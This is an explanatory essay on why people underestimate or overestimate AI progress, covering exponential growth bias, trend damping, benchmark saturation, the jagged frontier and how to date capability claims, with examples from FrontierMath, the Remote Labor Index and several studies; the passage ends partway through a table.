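# Static and dynamic mental models of technology, and why people underestimate the pace of AI improvement

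## Treating a technology as fixed and treating it as improving

A person's mental model of a technology is their set of beliefs about what it does well, what it does badly and when to trust it. Researchers who study people working alongside artificial intelligence (AI) use the term in this sense. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) examines how people form these models, because the models help predict when a person will defer to an AI system and how well the two will perform together. That work concerns the system a person is currently using. People also use their mental models to judge what a technology will do in the future, and those judgments depend on whether they treat the technology as fixed or improving.

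A person with a static model of a technology assumes that its capability stays where they last observed it. A dynamic model also includes how fast that capability is changing. A static model of a claw hammer will stay accurate enough for its owner's lifetime, but the same kind of model leads to errors when the technology's abilities change from one year to the next.

### "It cannot do my job"

Suppose a freelance designer said this of AI in the autumn of 2025. The evidence would have supported the designer. In October of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance commissions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test includes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare each AI deliverable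 with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The best AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work by itself) passed on 2.5% of projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* accurately reported that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks.

On a static view, "it cannot do my job" is a permanent fact about AI, while on a dynamic view it is a measurement from a particular date, and the designer should want to know the later results. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, three newer models scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the results in July, with a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. Part of the gain came from the software around the models, which the evaluators had also improved, for instance by adding a second agent that criticises the first one's work until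 it passes or the budget runs out.

The designer's sentence is still mostly true. *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that the top score on the leaderboard was still 15.8% on 7 September 2026, so the best agent was failing about five jobs in six. But the sentence will go out of date much sooner than it seemed it would. Epoch AI's own description of the index puts current scores in the low single digits, and the July results have already made that description out of date.

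### Three shapes of growth

A dynamic model needs a rate of change, which can take different forms. Here, *y* is the quantity that grows, *a* is its starting value and *t* is time.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: *y* = *a* + *bt*. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. If the quantity doubles in time *T*, its doubling time, then *y* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off under a ceiling *K*: *y* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*a* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)). Its curve is S-shaped and is also called a sigmoid. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where *y* is half the ceiling.

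All three columns in the table start at 1. The linear and exponential columns follow an example in the science review Inference. The logistic column has the same early doubling time as the exponential and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | Linear (add 10) | Exponential (double) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
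| 8 | 81 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 121 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 141 | 16,384 | 943 |

At step 4 the linear series is well ahead, and anyone comparing the two at that point would have picked the wrong one to end up larger. By step 10 the exponential series is ten times larger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the early part looks slow because each doubling brings as much growth as all the previous history. The series takes nine steps to climb from 1 to 512, and the tenth adds another 512.

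Early data can also mislead, because they fit both an exponential and a logistic curve. The exponential and logistic columns differ by about 6% at step 6, less than the error in many real measurements, but by a factor of seventeen at step 14. A good exponential fit to the past therefore cannot by itself rule out a later ceiling.

Doubling time is the most convenient way to state an exponential rate. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives two rules of thumb: something that grows by *x*% a week doubles in roughly 72/*x* weeks, and ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a doubling time of seven months for AI capabilities, which is equivalent to growth by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

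Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log₂ *y* = log₂ *a* + *t*/*T*, a straight line with slope 1/*T*. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. A reader who misses the axis labels can think that a quantity that triples every year is growing slowly and steadily.

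### Four ways to expect too little, and one to expect too much

People who say that others "underestimate AI" may have any of four mistakes in mind, and each has a different remedy.

One error is a belief about the present that has gone out of date. Someone who says in December 2026 that the best agent completes 2.5% of the freelance projects is making this error, and can correct it by looking up the current score, without any theory of growth. People can also overestimate current AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes both workers who overestimate what AI can do and workers who underestimate it. For underestimation, it cites experiments in which people avoided an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human.

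Another mistake is to forecast no change. The designer looks up the 15.8% and plans the next five years around it. Hardly anyone defends such a forecast aloud. More often, people assume it in their plans without saying so. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes a subtler form, in which people expect AI to improve, but only at the kinds of task it already does. An influential 2013 study of jobs and computerisation held that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, a limit that machine learning overcame in the following decade. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

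Erdil concludes that even a forecaster who extrapolates the present rate of change will miss abilities that do not exist yet. That seems right as a warning, but his alternative, which reasons from the computing needs of the human brain, is much looser. Its estimate of at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 depends on spreading a guess evenly over fifteen or more orders of magnitude.

The next mistake is to project growth in a straight line when it compounds. The best score on the freelance index rose by 13 points in about eight months, so the designer might add another 13 for the next eight and predict 29%. Multiplying the score by the same factor again, about 6.3, gives almost 100%, where exponential growth would have to stop because a success rate cannot go any higher. A logistic curve fitted to the same two scores, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 58%. Two scores are not enough to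 tell which forecast is best, especially since the test set-up changed between them. The straight line is a mistake only if growth does compound, and showing that would take more data.

The last mistake is to understand compounding but expect a trend to level off sooner than it does. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to a well-known AI trend and places the inflection point in the past. Whether it makes this mistake depends on the evidence about that trend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes the paper as an example of "exponential blindness", but that label blurs the difference between overlooking exponential growth and arguing, rightly or wrongly, that it has ended.

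The opposite error is to project a trend too far or too fast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* projects its seven-month doubling time forward to 2030 and gets systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the doubling time holding for about seven years. With a doubling time of ten months, the multiple drops below 400. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* gives another reason for overestimation. It argues that the public bases its beliefs on the most impressive outputs of each generation of systems, and so overrates both their reliability and their near-term progress. The complaint is an old one, and Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes a book chapter that counts 70 years of excessive hype about AI innovations.

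### Benchmarks, saturation and the jagged frontier

A benchmark, such as the Remote Labor Index, is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI systems. Most claims about the rate of AI progress rely on benchmark scores over time, so people can mistake a benchmark's limits for limits of the technology.

The most common limit is saturation, where systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark allows. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Their index measures only how tightly the top five scores cluster, so it can also be high when every system does badly. Saturation may mean that systems have mastered the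 task, or only that the test can no longer distinguish between them. In either case, scores stay flat even if the systems keep improving, so a reader may conclude that progress has stopped.

The other complication is that AI has no single level of ability. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "jagged frontier" to describe how AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on 18 tasks that suited it completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. The results reversed on a business case that the researchers had picked because it was beyond the model's ability. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the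 right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short guide to prompting it. This reversal comes from one task and one model from 2023, and Dell’Acqua and colleagues stress that the frontier "is not fixed".

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful at projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes but could not transcribe music. Because of this jaggedness, a person who generalises from one task can end up far too pessimistic or far too optimistic about AI, depending on the task.

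Regular use does not fully correct this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system's range to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks the system gets right, and danger grows in the gaps between them. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing over the long ones, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing over the longer ones. The model is theoretical and not based on measurement, but it suggests how someone who uses AI every day could keep meeting failures and not notice that the system has improved.

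### How far the idea goes

"Static mental model" is a descriptive label rather than an established psychological construct, and there is no standard test for it. The closest effects that researchers have studied are narrower. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition, and trend damping is the tendency to forecast that a trend will continue less steeply than it has in the data. Motivated reasoning, or judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, can produce the same low forecast even in someone who has no difficulty extrapolating trends.

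These effects do not mean that people underestimate AI in general. Participants in the 2023 mental-models study expected AI agents to do better on average than other people, and to vary less from one type of problem to another. Some of the people who say AI is underestimated also have a stake in the claim. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Julian Schrittwieser, who works at the AI company Anthropic, likened talk of an AI bubble in 2025 to the slow public reaction to COVID-19. The comparison fairly illustrates how people miss exponential growth, but it cannot show that AI will keep growing exponentially, since epidemics themselves level off.

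Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are much more about how technological change works than about the technologies themselves. If so, a low forecast may reflect a considered view of history, and calling it a bias doesn't resolve the dispute. Showing that someone underestimated AI requires a dated forecast and a later measurement of the same quantity. Someone who predicted in October 2025 that the best score on the freelance index would reach 5% by the following July underestimated the score, and someone who predicted 40% overestimated it. The headline about the 97% failure rate was neither an underestimate nor an overestimate, because it reported a result rather than a forecast.

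## Finding out what AI can do today

The headline about a 97% failure rate was easy to check, because anyone could trace it to a set of projects, a group of agents and a month. Most statements about AI are harder to check. "AI can't do legal research" could describe a free chatbot from 2023 or the best system on sale this week, and listeners may assume it means whichever system they last used. The first step in judging AI is therefore to replace that memory with evidence from a known date, by asking which model was tested, when it was released, what tools and how much computing time it had, what task it was given, and who tested it.

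### Dating a capability claim

The model's exact name matters because developers sell strong and weak models side by side. OpenAI, for instance, offered GPT-4o mini as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines 18,574 academic papers that test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models. In the paper's invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on some diagnostic problems, with no tools or web search, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each step is reasonable, but readers end up with a belief about all AI based on a test of one cheap model.

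Without a release date, nobody can tell how much has changed since the test. According to Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, an organisation that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was planning for a system that could do a couple of hours of work, but a few months later a single prompt could produce sixteen hours' worth. The publication date is a poor substitute for the release date, because a paper from 2026 may report tests from 2024 on a model from 2023. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test.

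A model's score can change with the tools and computing time it is given. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will misjudge how much the set-up matters. Web search can make a similar difference. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs on a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

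Repeated attempts count as computing time too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest part of that benchmark. The model solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, so it scored 13% on each run and 17% counting every problem it solved in at least one of them.

The task needs a narrow description because a broad one hides how much AI ability varies from task to task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that, in one set of published results, the model scored 100% on a security benchmark called ExploitBench and came last on Humanity's Last Exam.

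A developer that tests its own model can choose flattering settings and may even have seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI originally scored in its hardest tier. This access is a good reason for suspicion, but people can check whether it inflated the score. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

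### What one foolish answer does

Many people have never asked any of these questions, because they formed their opinion of AI in one sitting. The essay *Bimodal AI Beliefs* describes how this might happen. Someone hears big claims about a chatbot, signs up, and asks harder and harder questions about a subject they know well. When it eventually gets a detail wrong, they decide it is a toy and stop using it. People who use AI for work see the same kind of mistake, but also enough good results to forgive it, so the two groups' opinions diverge. The essay gives no data on how common this is.

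In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested why a single mistake could carry so much weight. They hypothesized that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, which they call human projection. Using human difficulty to judge ability works well with human pupils. A pupil who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus, so failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. In their model, a person's estimate of how difficult a task is for AI equals *λ* × (human difficulty) + (1 − *λ*) × (actual AI difficulty), where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

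For their laboratory experiments, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult who took the test. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level, and the share of people who got a problem wrong barely predicted whether ChatGPT would.

The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results, and on average they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised a prediction about another. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. This effect of difficulty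 was about half as strong for failures as for successes.

Dreyfuss and Raux also modeled someone who projects completely and chooses between a human and an AI for each of two tasks, one easy and one hard. They looked for stable outcomes, in which the person's choices fit their beliefs and those beliefs fit the results the choices produce. Using AI for only one task is never stable, even when it is the best policy, because success at that task convinces the person that AI must be better at both. Using AI for neither task is always stable, because a person who never uses AI never sees it succeed and so has nothing to correct a mistaken low opinion of it. In an extension where the AI improves over time, the person adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

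In one experiment, 117 people each made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and the other half with a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was found by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those with the black box were also less likely to choose the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to find the best policy. The researchers think that many people in that sample misjudged which problems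 humans found hard.

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, and it sometimes picks the answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For the useless answers, one group saw mistakes that a human might make, and the other saw stranger mistakes that were equally unhelpful. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might make a humanlike mistake and explain where to install one, or make a stranger mistake and discuss brands of baby food.

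After the stranger mistakes, people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further than after the human-like ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. These are about six and fifteen people, so the evidence on actual use is weak, though the evidence on beliefs and choice of link is much stronger. People reacted this way even though most of Dewey's answers were good and they had just read three useful ones.

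Both systems are old or simple by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments were too short to show whether people would have returned to a better system. But the theory suggests that many would never find out that a system had improved.

### Weaker versions and superseded models

People who do keep using AI may be using a weak version of it. *Bimodal AI Beliefs* says, without giving a figure, that most people use only free models. It also says that many of them first saw a model reason step by step in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. One Useful Thing says the best models anyone can download and modify, all Chinese, are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Someone who uses only those models can follow the news closely but have first-hand experience only of roughly last year's AI.

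Researchers have the same problem, and slow publishing makes it worse. Gringras and Salahshoor rated models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one on the market at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year.

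The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers leave out the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that it was 180 days before publication. Other assumptions about the delay gave gaps from about 4 to 15 points. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether sceptical researchers choose weak models to get the result they want, and found no sign of it. Papers with negative conclusions used models no further behind than papers with positive ones did. The two researchers did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

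*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a paper and the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review.

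Bin Tareaf and colleagues doubt that randomised trials lag behind mainly because they take a long time. Among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, trials were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials fell into that group. The difference arose because 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. If they are right, researchers could close much of the gap by choosing a current model when they register the trial, or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model. In half the trials, researchers did not specify which version they had used, so readers often can't date the evidence.

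### Systems the public cannot use

The best AI model available to the public may be less capable than the best one that exists. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, about a month before the public could use it. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* puts the cost of finding the solutions at around $2,000 of computing at the prices of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. During that month, someone could have carefully tested every public model and still underestimated what AI could do.

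Some of this gap turned out to be due to a lack of trying. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, later proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat windows. People knew by then that AI could solve the problem, which is a hint. Still, the fact that no public model has done something is weak evidence that none can.

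Which gaps matter depends on the question. A hospital choosing software for this year needs to know about the products it can buy, while anyone predicting what those products will do next year should also count the unreleased systems.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 6% to 97.6%

Tier 4 of FrontierMath shows how fast a correct statement can go out of date. It consists of research-level problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist days. The headline *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* was fair when it appeared in July 2025 (Wolf, 2025). The article reported that the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had scored 6.3%, or three problems out of 48, and that most leading models had scored zero. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 19% and, in early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet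 QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the model had also solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

The test changed over time, so these scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text to work with, because they kept reaching the limit. An AI-assisted review later found mistakes in the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in Tier 4 alone, which left 41 for scoring. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of those 41.

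For a rough estimate of how much the mistakes could matter, suppose that all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 and that no model could have got credit for them. o4-mini's three correct answers would then be about 10% of the remaining 29, which is still very low, but GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 would be 62% rather than 38%. So faulty problems explain little of the failure in July 2025, but they may explain a good part of the last jump.

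Some people concluded in the middle of this climb that progress had stopped. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it only slightly better than what they had before. Ostrovsky (2025), in *3 Common Misunderstandings About AI in 2025*, quotes a New Yorker article that called it "the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models has stalled". Ostrovsky replies that GPT-5 was mainly an attempt to deliver performance at lower cost, and that by the end of the year OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released models that did substantially better on economically valuable tasks. (He also puts GPT-5's release in May, which makes the recovery look slower than it was.)

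The disappointment with one product was understandable, but it was a mistake to judge the whole field's pace by the step from one product to the next, because a company chooses its own version numbers and may be aiming for a lower price. The best Tier 4 score had tripled by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, although the larger text allowance may have helped. That doesn't show that AI was improving at everything, and Ostrovsky himself expects slower progress where training data is expensive, as with agents that do people's shopping. But it is evidence against a general stall, which should have shown up in Tier 4 scores.

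Epoch AI worded its own headline about the easier FrontierMath problems more carefully. It wrote that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach "for today's models", so a later reader would know to look for newer results.

### Reading too much into a score

People can just as easily mistake a high score or an impressive demonstration for proof of general competence. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark in which AI models write fixes for real bug reports from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

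Those two faults push the score in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for both. A model may get credit for skill it doesn't have because it memorized the answer, and it may get no credit for a good fix. Even a perfect score on a sound version of the test would cover only bugs that somebody had already described and that automated tests could check, and fixing those is a small part of a programmer's job.

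Results also depend on the set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that Claude Opus 4.6's published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified would fall to 9.9% after nine downgrades, such as switching to an older model, switching to a weaker model from the same family and removing tools. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and all three involve a change of model, so the estimate is an illustration rather than a finding. Still, it shows how two people could quote figures from the same benchmark and reach opposite views of AI.

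GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze reports that it scored 39% on a closely related benchmark whose makers had rebuilt it without historical security flaws. That is still a serious ability, but it would be badly wrong to conclude from the 100% that the model could break into anything.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that the audience rarely hears about the failures. When OpenAI announced the ten solved problems, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom counted failures as well as successes. They chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, and accepted only proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the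 problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

That 3% can also make AI look less capable than it is. The list included only open problems, so it left out any Erdős problem that AI had solved before August 2026, and no mathematician who tried the remaining 68 had solved them. AI solved two of these without human help, for no more than $300 each, which would have been astonishing a year earlier.

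## Why unaided judgement puts future growth too low

Even when people know what AI can do today, most of them estimate by feel what it will do in a few years. Their estimates can be too low because they underestimate compound growth, or because they resist a conclusion they would rather not believe. The evidence that people misjudge compound growth is strong and goes back about fifty years, but the evidence that such resistance lowers their expectations of AI is much weaker.

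### How people misjudge compound growth

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, reports that people grossly underestimate exponential growth, whether they see it as numbers or as a graph. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment that asked people to forecast exponentially growing pollution. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2012), by Levy and Tasoff, describes it as the first experiment on the subject, to their knowledge. A follow-up experiment used the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before it, so the tenth should be 22,026.

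*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a simple formula for the error, based on the 1975 experiment. In a series *y* = e^(*bx*), where *x* counts the steps, each step multiplies the value by e^*b*, but people continue the series as if each step multiplied it by roughly e^(*βb*). A *β* of 1 would be accurate, but *β* is typically below 0.2. In the series above, *b* is 1, so someone with a *β* of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, they would expect the tenth number to be about 400. Showing people more of a series did not improve their forecasts, so a longer record of AI progress may not correct people's intuition.

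Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, found serious flaws in at least one classic and increasingly cited experiment in this field. Hamann treats the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth, and that errors can survive for decades if nobody checks the cited work. Many later experiments with different participants and methods have found the same bias, so the general finding doesn't depend on this one. But its flaws are a reason to trust the direction of the early results more than their exact numbers.

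Levy and Tasoff proposed a different formula. They objected that under the older one, people go wrong even after a single period, before any interest has had time to compound. The older formula also can't describe someone who ignores compounding completely, as about a third of their own participants did. In their version, a person expects only a fraction *α* of the interest to earn further interest, as if the rest went under a mattress:

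perceived value = *P* × [(1 + *αi*)^*t* + (1 − *α*)*it*]

Here *P* is the starting amount, *i* is the growth rate per period and *t* is the number of periods. A person with an *α* of 1 sees the growth correctly, while one with an *α* of 0 sees a straight line. After one period the formula gives *P*(1 + *i*) whatever the value of *α*, so the error begins in the second period.

In Levy and Tasoff's example, a dollar earns 9% a year for ten years and grows to $2.37. Someone who ignores compounding expects $1.90, and someone with the median *α* in their sample, 0.53, expects $2.02, which is 35 cents too low. If the dollar doubled every year instead, it would grow to $1,024, but the same person would expect about $75. So a bias that causes a small error in estimating savings can cause a very large one in forecasting something that grows as fast as computing power.

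These estimates come from a representative sample of Americans, whom Levy and Tasoff paid for accurate answers. The participants worked online and could use a calculator or ask a friend, but 96% still had an *α* below 1. The bias was no weaker in older or better-educated people, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Most people also don't know they have it. In a separate laboratory experiment, mistakes cost participants an average of $13.94, but they were willing to pay only $5.76 for the correct answer. This may explain why people who have a calculator don't use it.

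Researchers still disagree about which formula best describes the error. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes Levy and Tasoff's idea as a weighted average of the linear and the correct answers, which matches the original formula only when *α* is 0 or 1. For the dollar that doubles every year, an *α* of 0.53 gives $548 with the weighted average and $75 with the original formula, so an *α* estimated with one can't be used in the other. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) argues that a polynomial, in which growth depends on powers of time, fits people's estimates better than an exponential with the wrong rate. All of these formulas describe people who expect too little growth.

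### When it makes sense to flatten a trend

People also flatten trends that don't compound. In studies of judgemental forecasting, such as *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022), people look at a graph of past values and estimate the next ones. Their forecasts tend to be less steep than the past trend, whether it rises or falls, an effect called trend damping. If sales have grown by 10 units a month, for instance, a forecaster might expect them to grow by 6 or 7.

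Trend damping can be a good habit, because many real trends weaken. A product runs out of new customers, or a competitor copies it. Suppose half of all series that have been rising by 10 a month carry on at that rate and the other half stop. A forecaster who can't tell which kind they have minimizes their average squared error by predicting a rise of 5. In an experiment where every series carries on rising by 10, the same forecaster will look biased every time. Some standard statistical methods also damp trends by design.

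Whether a damped forecast of AI is a mistake depends on whether AI progress is like the trends that weaken. If it is a mistake, the error is larger when growth compounds. Someone who predicts a yearly rise of 80% instead of a doubling has cut the growth rate by only a fifth, but after ten years their forecast is 357 times the starting value instead of 1,024 times. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown of that size, but someone who damps out of habit hasn't checked whether those reasons apply.

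### What Americans expected of AI in 2017

Few researchers have tested these ideas on AI directly. The most extensive attempt is *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral thesis in business administration from the University of Utah. Meikle ran six studies with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money, and paid them between 10 and 30 cents each.

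On 19 September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people to name the year when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or had already done it. By his count, AI had already done four of them, but the median answer was 2020 for beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and scanning legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% of people said computers would never do these tasks.

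AI had arguably done another four of the tasks, such as translating well enough that a hundred random people couldn't tell the result from a human translation. The median answers for these were between 2025 and 2030, though 30% of participants said computers would never write music that could pass for a human's. The last four tasks were clearly beyond AI at the time. More than half of the participants thought no computer would ever write a blockbuster screenplay, and 73% thought none would ever found a religion.

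Meikle took the answers about completed tasks as support for exponential growth bias, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that participants didn't know the tasks had been completed. An AI called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals in a 20-day tournament earlier that year. Anyone who gave a later date had missed the news, and understanding exponential growth would not have told them about it. Some participants may also have used a stricter standard. Meikle's evidence on cancer was that IBM's Watson system had chosen the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases, but someone who answered "2030" may have been thinking of routine, reliable diagnosis.

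Contrary to Meikle's hypothesis, the public's median predictions for human-level AI were earlier than those of experts. He defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked some of a new group of 388 people by what year there would be a 50% chance and a 90% chance of such a system. Their median answers were 2040 and 2055, compared with 2045 and 2075 in an earlier survey of experts.

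The rest of the group predicted when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with it and can't tell that it is a computer. They gave 2030 for a 50% chance and 2050 for a 90% chance, while experts had said 2040 and 2075. The experts had answered four to eight years before the public did, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable. Meikle suggests that experts may pay too much attention to the obstacles they know about, or may be too optimistic because they work on the problem themselves. In either case, if the public generally expected less of AI than experts do, its dates should have been later than the experts' dates, but they were earlier.

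Meikle's third study measured exponential growth bias without reference to AI. He asked 455 people to imagine a $1 bank deposit growing at one of six yearly rates, and to guess as best they could, without calculating, what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years.

| Yearly growth | Correct value after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct value after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
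| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45 | 79.2% |
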